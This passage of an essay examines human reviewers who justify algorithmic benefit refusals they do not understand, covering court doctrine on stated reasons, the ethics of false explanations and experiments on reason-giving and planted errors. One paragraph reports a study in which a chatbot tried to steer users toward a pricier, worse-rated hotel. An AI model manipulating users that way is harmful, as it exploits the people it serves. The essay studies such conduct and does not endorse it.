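Courts dealt with after-the-fact reasons long before anyone used software to make decisions. The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them benefit from those shares on the same terms as other holders, citing earlier court rulings about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order. The SEC then tried to defend the order by pointing to its own expertise, but the Court refused to consider this because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency based it on.

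After losing to the managers, the SEC reconsidered and issued the same order with reasons drawn from its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947. A claimant who successfully challenges the sentence about the payslips could similarly receive a second refusal that mentions her savings.

The Court applied the doctrine again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the United States illegally as children. It gave essentially one reason, that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge had found that explanation inadequate, a new secretary wrote a memo that added policy reasons. By five votes to four, the Court held that the department couldn't use the added reasons to defend its 2017 decision. It could either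 explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the rule keeps agencies accountable and gives the public confidence that their reasons aren't just convenient positions for a lawsuit.

Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, but here the head of the agency had given an official explanation. He has a point about efficiency, because the department could have reissued the decision the next day with the memo attached. But making the department decide again at least gives someone a chance to reconsider, which the caseworker never did.

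English courts are a little more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council had refused to house a homeless family and given its reason in a letter. When the family challenged the refusal, the council's officer said in a sworn statement that he had really decided on a different ground. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision, saying that late evidence about reasons should generally be for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An official may correct a typing error or clarify an ambiguous phrase, but may not replace one reason with another.

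The officer in *Ermakov* may well have been telling the truth about his real reason. The court still held the council to its letter, because a person who receives reasons has to be able to rely on them when deciding whether to fight. So the rule doesn't select the reason that drove the decision. It selects the one that the office gave at the time. The benefits office shows how far apart these can be:

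| | In the refusal letter | Offered only in court |
|---|---|---|
| **Drove the decision** | "The model recommended refusal, and I followed it." The court considers it and may well find it inadequate. | The caseworker admits that he followed the score. The office can't use this to save the refusal, but the claimant can use it to attack. |
| **Did not drive the decision** | "The claimant has not provided sufficient evidence of her loss of income." The court normally accepts it as the office's reason. | The office's lawyer finds the savings in the bank statement. The court normally disregards them. |

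American judges call a reason "post hoc" when an agency first gives it after acting. The caseworker thought of the payslips after making up his mind but before the letter went out, so his reason was not post hoc in the legal sense. Of the four sentences, the honest one in the letter may be the easiest to overturn, since no eligibility rule allows an office to refuse a claim because of a model's output. This gives a well-advised office an incentive to cite the payslips instead.

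### Can a court look behind the letter?

A court can sometimes look behind the reason an official gives. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the commerce secretary's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law, but documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court found that the stated reason seemed to have been contrived and sent the matter back to him.

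Similarly, the caseworker settled on the outcome and then looked for support. But the challengers in the census case had thousands of pages of records, including internal emails, and American courts usually allow inquiry into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. A caseworker who spends a few minutes on a file leaves no such records. He may also believe what he wrote, in which case "contrived" is the wrong word and his testimony in court would be sincere.

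Under the duty of candour in English law, a public body facing judicial review must give the court a full and honest account of how it made the decision. That account should include the score, but it may not show how much the score mattered, because the caseworker can only report what he thinks happened. Participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were no better at identifying what had influenced them than outsiders were at guessing it.

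The claimant may do better by comparing files than by arguing about the reviewer's state of mind. If the office paid dozens of people who had the same gap in their payslips, she can argue that it treated like cases differently without explanation, which both American and English courts may treat as a ground for overturning a decision. This argument is a legal version of the counterfactual test. She would have difficulty getting the other files, because they are confidential and she has no particular reason to suspect they exist.

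In some systems, the claimant can avoid this question. In Britain, for example, she can appeal to a tribunal that decides for itself whether she is entitled to the benefit. She sends in the payslips, the tribunal applies the eligibility rules, and neither the score nor the caseworker's stated reason has to affect the result. The false reason can still harm her if it persuades her not to appeal.

### A reviewer who satisfies both sets of rules

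As first described, the caseworker is in some legal danger. He can't interpret the score, and his office would struggle to show what he contributed. A few improvements would make him much safer:

| Rule | What the office could add | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Written authority to override, and a log showing that he opened the whole file | He decides from the score before opening it |
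| The Amsterdam court's approach | A short interview with each claimant | He has made up his mind before the call |
| Britain's 2025 test | A record of the evidence he considered before signing | He looks only for grounds to refuse |
| California's definition, if it applied | Training in what the scores mean | He never departs from a high score |
| *Chenery* and *Ermakov* | A specific reason in every letter | He would have found a different reason if that one had been missing |

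A court that knew the facts in the last column might still rule against the office, particularly under the British test. But the claimant would have to prove those facts, while the office would have all the documents in the middle column. If the court accepted that the reviewer's involvement was meaningful, she would also lose the protections of Article 22 and, on the Dutch court's reading, the right to an explanation of the model. She would have to rely on the stated reason, which is true, relevant and given on time.

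There are good arguments for not asking judges to go further. If people could challenge every refusal by disputing what the official was really thinking, offices would spend much of their time in court, and officials would learn to describe their thoughts carefully. Strandburg's defence of reasons that an outsider can check also applies here, although such checks do little to constrain a caseworker who can find a gap in almost any file and cite it as the reason.

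When an agency can't explain each output, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* would accept substitutes, including "short, plain-language reason letters" and a chance to contest the result. The claimant already has a short letter in plain language and a right of appeal.

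## Is it wrong to justify a decision one does not understand?

The caseworker's letter may well hold up in court, but the claimant could still complain that it deceived her. This complaint is harder to establish than it looks, because the payslips really are missing. The letter falsely suggests, though, that the office refused her for that reason.

People often mislead each other with true sentences. A man who overslept can tell his boss, "There was an accident on the ring road," which may be true but implies that the accident made him late. If the letter prints the sentence about the payslips under the heading "Reason for decision", it goes further, because it explicitly presents that sentence as the reason instead of only implying it.

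### Must a deceiver know the truth?

A liar states what he believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The caseworker would be lying if he knew that the score had decided the case and cited the payslips to hide this. Some reviewers probably do this, since no eligibility rule lets them give the score as a reason.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a different failing in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter chooses his words to get something done and doesn't care whether they are true, though they may be. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable "whenever circumstances require someone to talk without knowing what he is talking about". He was thinking mainly of people who feel they must have an opinion on every public question, but a form that requires a reason from someone who can't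 know it has the same effect. A caseworker filling in such a form is bullshitting if he writes whatever his manager will accept without asking himself whether it describes how he decided.

A sincere caseworker asks himself why he made a decision and gets the answer wrong. Thinking harder about his motives would probably not have helped, given how badly people did at this in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. But he might have remembered paying a claim with the same gap the day before. How much he is to blame depends on whether he could easily have found out that he was wrong, and whether anyone had warned him to check.

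Rubel and colleagues hold that when deception is wrong, it is wrong partly because it gets around a person's ability to decide for her own reasons. Whichever of these caseworkers wrote the account, the claimant relies on something false when she decides whether to appeal and what to argue.

### Deceiving through an honest employee

Someone who sends a lie through a messenger who believes it is still the liar. The benefits office is a harder case because no manager writes the false sentence. A manager could still produce false sentences reliably, in four steps:

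1. Buy a model that gives a score without grounds.
2. Require caseworkers to record a ground for every refusal.
3. Offer them only the grounds in the eligibility rules.
4. Print whatever they choose in the letter as the office's reason.

Every refusal will then appear to be based on an eligibility rule, whatever actually caused it. Similarly, a food company could fill jars from unmarked vats and ask conscientious staff to label them by how the contents look.

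Whether the manager is deceiving anyone depends on what she knows. At first she may honestly believe that her staff decide from the file. Suppose an auditor then compares old cases and estimates that the stated ground made no difference in about 60 of the 200 refusals the office sends each month, but can't tell which 60. The manager can truthfully say that any one letter is probably accurate, since the chance is 70%. But she also knows that about 60 people a month will get a false reason. If she changes nothing, the office is knowingly misleading them, even though nobody there can tell which letters are false.

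She might reply that she only wants prompt, readable letters and that the false reasons are a side effect. Many people judge foreseen side effects less harshly than deliberate aims. But the philosopher David Enoch argues that we should judge a state's actions by their foreseeable consequences, not by its intentions. Huq finds this argument persuasive in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Even if Enoch is wrong, the reply is weak, because the letters reassure people only as long as they believe the stated reasons are the real ones, and an office that depends on this belief can't easily call it a side effect.

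Rubel and colleagues describe a related manoeuvre, which they call agency laundering. In their example, a business owner who wants to replace her older employees with cheaper contractors hires a consultant she knows will recommend this. She then follows the recommendation and cites the report as her rationale. In general, someone launders her agency when she has the authority to act but in practice hands the decision to another person or process, claims that its conclusions have qualities such as neutrality, and so hides her own part in it.

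The benefits office doesn't quite fit that definition, because it lets the model decide but says the caseworker weighed the evidence. Having both a model and a caseworker, the office can assure the claimant that an officer considered her case, then blame the software if a newspaper later asks about thousands of wrongful refusals.

### What the claimant loses

Washington, D.C., dismissed some of maths teacher Sarah Bax's colleagues because of scores from an opaque model. She asked how the city could defend rating its staff by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, quotes her question and argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to put their interests to decision-makers and adjust their behaviour to the rules. Vredenburgh applies this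 right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use algorithms.

*The Right to Explanation* opens with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. The claimant is better off than K. in most respects, but K. knows that he has not been given an explanation. The article argues that false explanations are "instrumentally useless or harmful" because people who act on them do no better.

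The harm to the claimant goes beyond her failed appeal. She will now keep every payslip, and may move again to save on rent without knowing that this could count against her next claim. She also can't object to a rule that penalises moving, because she doesn't know it exists. Other people can't see the pattern either. Suppose a women's refuge helps ten residents whose claims the office refused because they had moved often. One letter mentions payslips, another a late form, another an unsigned page. The refuge will conclude that its residents need help with paperwork, whereas ten letters without reasons would have made it more suspicious.

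Vredenburgh does not think people usually need to know what an official was thinking. This view may seem to excuse the caseworker. The article's example is an Australian system for detecting welfare debts. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so it wrongly billed people with seasonal jobs, who had earned little or nothing in the weeks when they claimed welfare. Once the method was public, anyone could see the mistake without asking about an official's motives.

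People did need to know the rule the system was following, though, and the caseworker's letter conceals it. The letter implies that the office refuses claims with missing payslips, when it often pays them. A published description of the model might well help the claimant more than an honest account of the caseworker's thoughts, but his sentence gives her no reason to look for that description.

Not everyone accepts a right to explanation. In "No right to an explanation", Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's notice of the article, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025). Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their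 outcomes. Even if these critics are right, the caseworker's letter is no more acceptable, because having no duty to explain a decision doesn't entitle someone to make up an explanation.

### What the public cannot see

Voters have an interest in the letters too, because they may want a say in how much of the benefits system runs automatically. John Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) is the best-known statement of this worry, with "algocracy" meaning rule by algorithm. Danaher argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it, and that algorithms threaten both conditions even when they improve the results. He distinguished hiddenness, when people don't know how an institution collects and uses their data, from opacity, when they can't follow how the system works. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation,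 in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it.

A reviewer's rationalisations make both problems harder to notice. If a member of parliament asks how many refusals a computer decided, the benefits office can answer "none" and produce a reviewer's signature for each. It could also publish statistics on its reasons for refusal. If "insufficient evidence" were the most common, parliament might well pay for a campaign to remind claimants to send payslips, even though the reviewers gave that reason without knowing why the algorithm had refused the claims.

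Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that when people can't tell whether a human or a machine is in control, they may choose a remedy that doesn't fit the problem or even makes it worse. In their example, social media users who believe that moderation is automatic blame software for human moderators' mistakes, although real automation might be the cure. In the benefits office, people would make the opposite error and blame careless caseworkers for the model's mistakes. The natural remedy would then be to rely more on the model.

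The same uncertainty hides a political disagreement. Some voters may be happy for software to decide claims and want the office to admit that it does. Others may want officials to decide them again, which costs money. Voters can't debate this while the office's records list officials as already deciding every claim.

### Who gets the blame

When a wrongful refusal comes to light, the caseworker's name is on the decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system over which they had limited control fails, and so protects the technology at their own expense.

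One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they did so because of what their instruments showed, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

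In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have been watching a video on her phone, so she was hardly blameless. But a person can be partly at fault and still be in a crumple zone, because being in one means taking more than one's share of the blame.

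Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who ran it couldn't have known it had malfunctioned. The accidents became public only slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that crumple zones are more likely to form right after a dramatic public accident. Wrongful refusals, like the overdoses, tend to come to light one at a time, so the public might well blame a large scandal on the office or its vendor instead of the caseworkers.

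The caseworker is in more danger from individual complaints, and the sentence he writes to justify each refusal adds to it. By signing it, he comes close to stating that he understood the algorithm and agreed with it, which no pilot has to do for the autopilot after each flight. If a manager investigates a refusal, the reason the caseworker made up will be the best evidence that he controlled the decision.

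He deserves some of the blame. He could have opened the bank statement or compared the claim with others he had paid, but he could not have found out about the address changes. It seems fair to hold him responsible for the sentence he wrote but not for the score, with some allowance for how hard his office made it to write anything else.

### Can a false reason be kind?

Defenders of the human signature can point to cases where a person helps by being present, without deciding anything. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a family who were outraged when a doctor, speaking by video link on a hospital robot's screen, told a patient that he was dying. The family objected to how the news was delivered, not to how the prognosis was reached. A caseworker who phones the claimant, listens to her and explains how to appeal may likewise make a refusal easier to bear.

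People may not always want to deal with a human. Huq points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess one's failings, and that some people might find an impersonal machine more respectful. But even where human contact helps, the person providing it doesn't have to give a false reason. A doctor can be gentle about the result of a scan without pretending that she found the tumour by hand.

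Caseworkers' signatures might also keep claimants comfortable until they get used to automated decisions. According to a story that may be apocryphal, instant cake mix sold badly in the 1950s until the manufacturer made home bakers add a fresh egg, which let them feel that they had done some of the baking. Using signatures this way is reasonable when the new system is better than the old one and the reassurance harms nobody. Adding an egg was harmless, but in the benefits office, comforting other claimants harms those who waste their appeals. An office that sincerely meant the arrangement to be temporary could also set a date for telling the public about it.

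Justifying a decision one does not understand is easiest to defend when the decision is a correct refusal. Suppose the claimant's savings are above the limit, and the model's score combined hundreds of details in a way nobody could explain in a letter. The caseworker refuses the claim because of the score but cites the savings as the reason. An accurate description of the model would only confuse the claimant, but she can understand the reason given, check it against her bank statement and plan to claim again when her savings run down.

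A principle from Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* seems to support this. It holds that a way of guiding people can be suitable even if it "obscures or outright misrepresents why we act as we should", provided that it gets them to the right end. A child might avoid a hot stove because she understands burns, which Ferreira calls knowing conformity, or because her parents told her to, which is mere conformity. She stays safe either way. Much of life depends on such a division of labour, including most people's dealings with doctors.

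The letter about the savings implies that the claimant will qualify once her savings fall below the limit. If the office would then pay her, the letter is good guidance, and she has lost little by not knowing about the score. But if her score would still be high and the caseworker would look for another gap, she will wait months, reapply and be refused again. Ferreira assumes from the start that the process works and that its aims are justified, and defends people who follow guidance, not officials who give false reasons for it.

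A decision may still wrong the person it affects in some way, even when the outcome is right. Rubel and colleagues discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Loomis would plausibly have received the same sentence without the score, so it may not have harmed him. Rubel and colleagues argue that the court still wronged him, because he couldn't understand how the tool had assessed him or use that understanding to make his case.

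The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had explained that factors independent of the score supported it. Nothing in the case suggests he invented them. But a judge who based the sentence on the score and then looked through the file for supporting factors could have given the same explanation.

The defence also wrongly assumes that the office must choose between a reason people can follow and one they can't. If the caseworker checks the savings before he signs, he can write, "Your savings are above the limit, so the rules do not allow us to pay you. A computer model also recommended refusal, and we do not know why." This explanation is barely longer than the original, and the claimant can understand all of it.

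### Judges have hunches too

In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in print that he often decided cases on a hunch and worked out the justification afterwards. If judges can do this and keep their reputations, it may seem unfair to condemn a caseworker for doing the same.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made a related complaint in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019). When we ask a judge to explain a ruling, we want to hear about her beliefs and aims, not the activity of her neurons, which she couldn't describe anyway. They argue that it is unreasonable to demand far more detail from an algorithm. Huq likewise calls other minds "just as much black boxes" as machine-learning tools, and notes that courts work with human witnesses despite doubts about their candour. He adds that the state often gives no reasons, for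 instance when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that requiring them everywhere would overwhelm it.

These are good arguments against people who hold machines to a higher standard than humans, but they do little to defend the caseworker, because he is a human. We would object just as strongly if he had tossed a coin and then cited the payslips as his reason. Huq's examples of unexplained decisions don't help him either, because when the Supreme Court declines a case without giving reasons, it doesn't mislead anyone about why.

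The objection excuses the caseworker only if judges' reasons are as unconnected to their decisions as his are to his. Sometimes they are. A judge may rule against a defendant because she dislikes his accent and then write three pages about the evidence, which is a rationalisation in the same sense. But a judge usually forms a hunch after she has read the papers and heard the witnesses, so the things she later cites could at least have influenced it. The caseworker's decision came from a number that the payslips did not influence.

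American judges also say that an opinion sometimes "won't write", meaning that the judge tries to defend her first view, fails, and changes her mind. It would be useful to know how often this happens, because a judge who can write up every hunch is not much better than the caseworker. When judges rely on someone else's conclusion, they can say so. Ferreira describes courts that accept another body's decision without examining its reasoning, sometimes because they lack the expertise to judge it. Ferreira notes that these courts usually cite the decision they rely on.

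### When rationalising is useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defended rationalisation in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020). People act partly from habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain useful information that nobody has put into words. On Cushman's account, a person who rationalises an act works out what beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopts them. The explanation is a fiction, because the person didn't reason that way before acting. But if the act came from a good habit, the new beliefs will often be true, and the person can use them in situations the habit doesn't cover.

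Suppose a woman always walks home by the long road and has never thought about why. When a visitor asks, she says the short cut is dangerous. She may have picked up the habit from neighbours who had good reason for it, so the reason she made up on the spot may be correct, and she can now use it to warn the visitor.

If this is right, a judge who rationalises a sound hunch may come to understand the law better. To learn from the model in the same way, the caseworker would have to guess what it was responding to, and he can only guess at things he can see.

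Suppose the caseworker handles 200 claims, of which 100 have missing payslips. In each half, 30 people have moved often, and the model recommends refusing exactly those 30. Missing payslips make no difference, since the refusal rate is 30% in both halves. But the caseworker follows the model and cites missing payslips in all 30 refusals where he can. If he then adopts the belief that would make sense of those refusals, he will think missing payslips are a sign of ineligibility. He also paid 70 claims with missing payslips, which is evidence against this belief, but he never had to write a reason for paying them.

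If the model responded mainly to something the reviewer could see, such as missed appointments, his guesses might be better and he might learn something true. Cushman's argument therefore gives some support to reviewers who can see roughly what their system responds to. Even then, the argument concerns how rationalising can improve a person's later thinking, while the claimant needs an accurate reason now.

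### Reasons that bind

Judges also differ from reviewers in that the reasons they give can affect later decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq cites, argued that giving a reason commits the speaker to something general. A judge who releases a tenant from a lease because the landlord cut off the heating has to do the same for the next tenant in that position, or explain what is different. Even if she thought of the reason after making her decision, it can still determine the next one. When the caseworker cites missing payslips, that reason does not change how the model scores later claims.

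This reply is partly right, but it exaggerates how far people bind themselves. Higher courts publish opinions that lawyers quote in later cases, but refusal letters go into separate files where no other claimant will see them. An official who decided every claim without software could cite missing payslips one day and overlook them the next without anybody noticing.

Huq makes a stronger objection, that algorithms are the ones truly bound by reasons. The people who build a model choose its goal, data and inputs before anyone applies it to a particular claimant. Their reasons are then fixed in the code, where Huq thinks they may be harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons a court gives. A model that nobody is retraining does give identical claims identical scores, and no judge can guarantee that consistency.

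But people can hold an office to a rule only if they know what it is.

| | Does it govern the next case? | Can the next person cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| A higher court's published opinion | Usually | Yes |
| An official's unspoken hunch | Perhaps | No |
| The model's rule | Yes | Only if the office discloses it |
| The caseworker's sentence about payslips | No | Only if she sees the letter, and it wouldn't help |

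Of these, only the published opinion reliably does both, so the reply works for some judges but not for human decision-makers in general.

An office could require reviewers to apply their stated reasons to every later claim. In the example with 200 claims, the caseworker would then have to refuse the 70 people with missing payslips whom he had paid, or stop using missing payslips as a reason to refuse the other 30. Refusing all 100 would be consistent but much worse than refusing 30. The rule helps only if reviewers are willing to drop a reason when they see what it would require. The caseworker might be willing, since by the tenth refusal he would probably notice that he had never really thought missing payslips were enough to refuse a claim.

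## Which changes make a reviewer's reasons reflect real judgement?

Reviewers who have to write down a reason may find that they don't have one and change their decision, or they may write something plausible and keep it. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether requiring reasons improves decisions. Their participants were students in a data science course at an American university.

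Each student drafted a short research proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes, which the researchers had set it up to split evenly between sound and flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with invented references. The others proposed an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted what a result would mean, or recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

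| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who gave reasons accepted significantly fewer of all four kinds of flawed suggestion. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, but that difference could be chance. A third group could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. Almost as many, 31%, accepted everything when they had to click on each item, so requiring separate decisions doesn't seem to help much by itself.

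The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", or repeated the suggestion's stated benefits. Some students also gave poor reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Twenty-four students objected that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Those 18 would presumably also have rejected a real theory that contradicted their hypothesis.

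So requiring reasons can improve decisions even when the reasons are poor evidence of understanding. By the rule for updating on an approval, a student's acceptance multiplied the odds that a suggestion was sound by 81/65, or about 1.2, when students only clicked, and by 86/41, or about 2.1, when they also wrote reasons. An observer would have learned more from a student's acceptance than from the words "worth adding".

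It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Writing a reason takes time, which may have helped, and being asked for one may hint that some suggestions are wrong. Tao and colleagues think a hint can't be the whole explanation, because students didn't become more suspicious of sound suggestions. But a hint could also make people read more carefully, which would produce the same pattern. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a real tool would produce, so only the difference between the groups is informative.

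The caseworker already writes a reason for every refusal, and this doesn't stop him from following the score. Unlike the students, who could compare each suggestion with a proposal they had just written, he has nothing to compare the score with, and he can always find a gap to cite as his reason. Requiring reasons probably helps most when a wrong recommendation is hard to defend.

Having to write a response doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned tasks with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People without any protection went along with 72% of its attempts. A warning at the right moment cut this to 54%, but among people who also had to write a reply to the warning the figure was 63%, which was not significantly different from either. The groups were too small to show that writing a reply made the warning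 less effective. Replying to a warning is also a different task from justifying a decision, so this result doesn't refute the one with students.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many institutions ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the algorithm. The Home Office's IPIC tool works this way, and Green cites American agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials need a second person to validate a change to the tool's estimate, but not to accept it. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may contribute to that low rate, but nobody seems to have tested this by removing the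 step.

There is a good argument for checking overrides. Green cites evidence that American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. But questioning only the reviewers who disagree with the algorithm makes agreeing the safe choice, as with IPIC. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive. The student experiment is encouraging but inconclusive, because its comparison group wrote no reasons. A better test would compare reviewers who justify every decision with reviewers who justify only their overrides.

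The main drawback is the extra time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five, or 22 seconds more per decision. At that rate, an office with 10,000 claims a year would spend an extra 61 hours, though a benefits file would surely take longer to justify than a writing tip. Reviewers may also start reusing sentences, as some students did by writing "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. The office could reduce both problems by asking for full reasons in a random tenth of cases and telling reviewers which ones before they decide.

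### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

If the caseworker had to record his decision and reasons before seeing the score, the reasons couldn't be rationalisations of the score, though they might still be rationalisations of a hunch. If he wrote "pay", saw a score of 0.87 and switched to "refuse", citing the payslips, the record would show that he hadn't objected to the payslips before seeing the score.

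Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known experiment on this idea. In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, had to click a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

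| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, click or wait (combined) | 27% | 48% |

The slower designs helped, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any kind of delay. People found these designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that chose a design based on staff preference might well choose badly.

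Later tests are less encouraging. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the last of three cases, the statements clearly pointed one way and a fictitious AI contradicted them. Of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, and only 43% of their final answers were right. The other group scored 34% at the same step, but the difference was not significant. Only ten of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's wrong answer, but 32 gave "medium" as their final answer. A larger second experiment also found no significant difference in final accuracy.

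*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors gained nothing overall from giving their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Seventy American doctors worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points on the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so sticking to a first opinion would usually have been a mistake. Judging first is more useful when the reviewer can catch the system's errors.

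Whether reviewers keep their own answer also depends on how sure they are of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which people answered a question and then found that an AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. A caseworker who writes "pay" without much conviction will probably abandon that decision if the algorithm disagrees.

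Still, a record of the reviewer's first judgement is valuable even if the reviewer later gives way. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion, and that an auditor or committee should settle disagreements. That would have protected the 66% who started out right. The office would have to pay someone to read every file properly, which may cancel much of the saving that led it to buy a model. If it uses a language model, it should also keep the reviewer's answer out of the model's input. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently, but saw signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answer had influenced it.

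### Planting errors

An office could find out whether any of these changes had worked by planting wrong recommendations in the queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for staff who check the work of AI systems at these companies, and reports that nobody has published such a test.

Suppose the benefits office plants 200 wrong recommendations over several months and its caseworkers overrule 30. The detection rate is 30/200, or 15%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where p is the detection rate and n is the number of planted errors, gives

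p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.15 ± 0.049

or about 10% to 20%. (Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 10.7% to 20.6%.) Even at the top of that range, caseworkers let about four in five wrong recommendations through.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If ten caseworkers received 20 planted errors each, one might have caught 15 of the 30 errors caught overall, while the other nine caught about 8% of theirs. The office would also struggle to judge individuals from only 20 errors each. A caseworker who caught 3 of 20 has the same 15% rate, but the Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

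The office also needs to measure how often caseworkers overrule correct recommendations, because caseworkers who overrule 15% of recommendations, right or wrong, will also catch 15% of planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests software that checks scientific papers, deals with this by including a clean copy of each paper. Suppose caseworkers catch 15% of planted errors and overrule only 4 of 200 recommendations that the office knows to be right. They approve 98% of right recommendations and 85% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, their approval raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 90% to about 91%.

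The choice of errors matters at least as much as the arithmetic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers, the first set of which was so basic that AI models caught them easily. Some of the better errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In a benefits office, a reviewer would fairly easily notice a payslip from the wrong month, but would find it much harder to notice that a letter from a women's refuge explaining the address changes was missing.

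Planted errors measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a small change would make them test reasons as well. The office could give the same file to two groups of caseworkers, with the recommendation "refuse" for one and "pay" for the other. If most people in both groups approved the recommendation they saw and wrote equally confident reasons, their reasons would have failed the reversal test. The office would have to intercept these files before anyone sent a letter, and tell staff in advance that such tests happen, since secret tests could easily look like entrapment. The warning may make people check more carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective review of software, recommends planted faults partly for that reason.

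### Auditing samples of approvals

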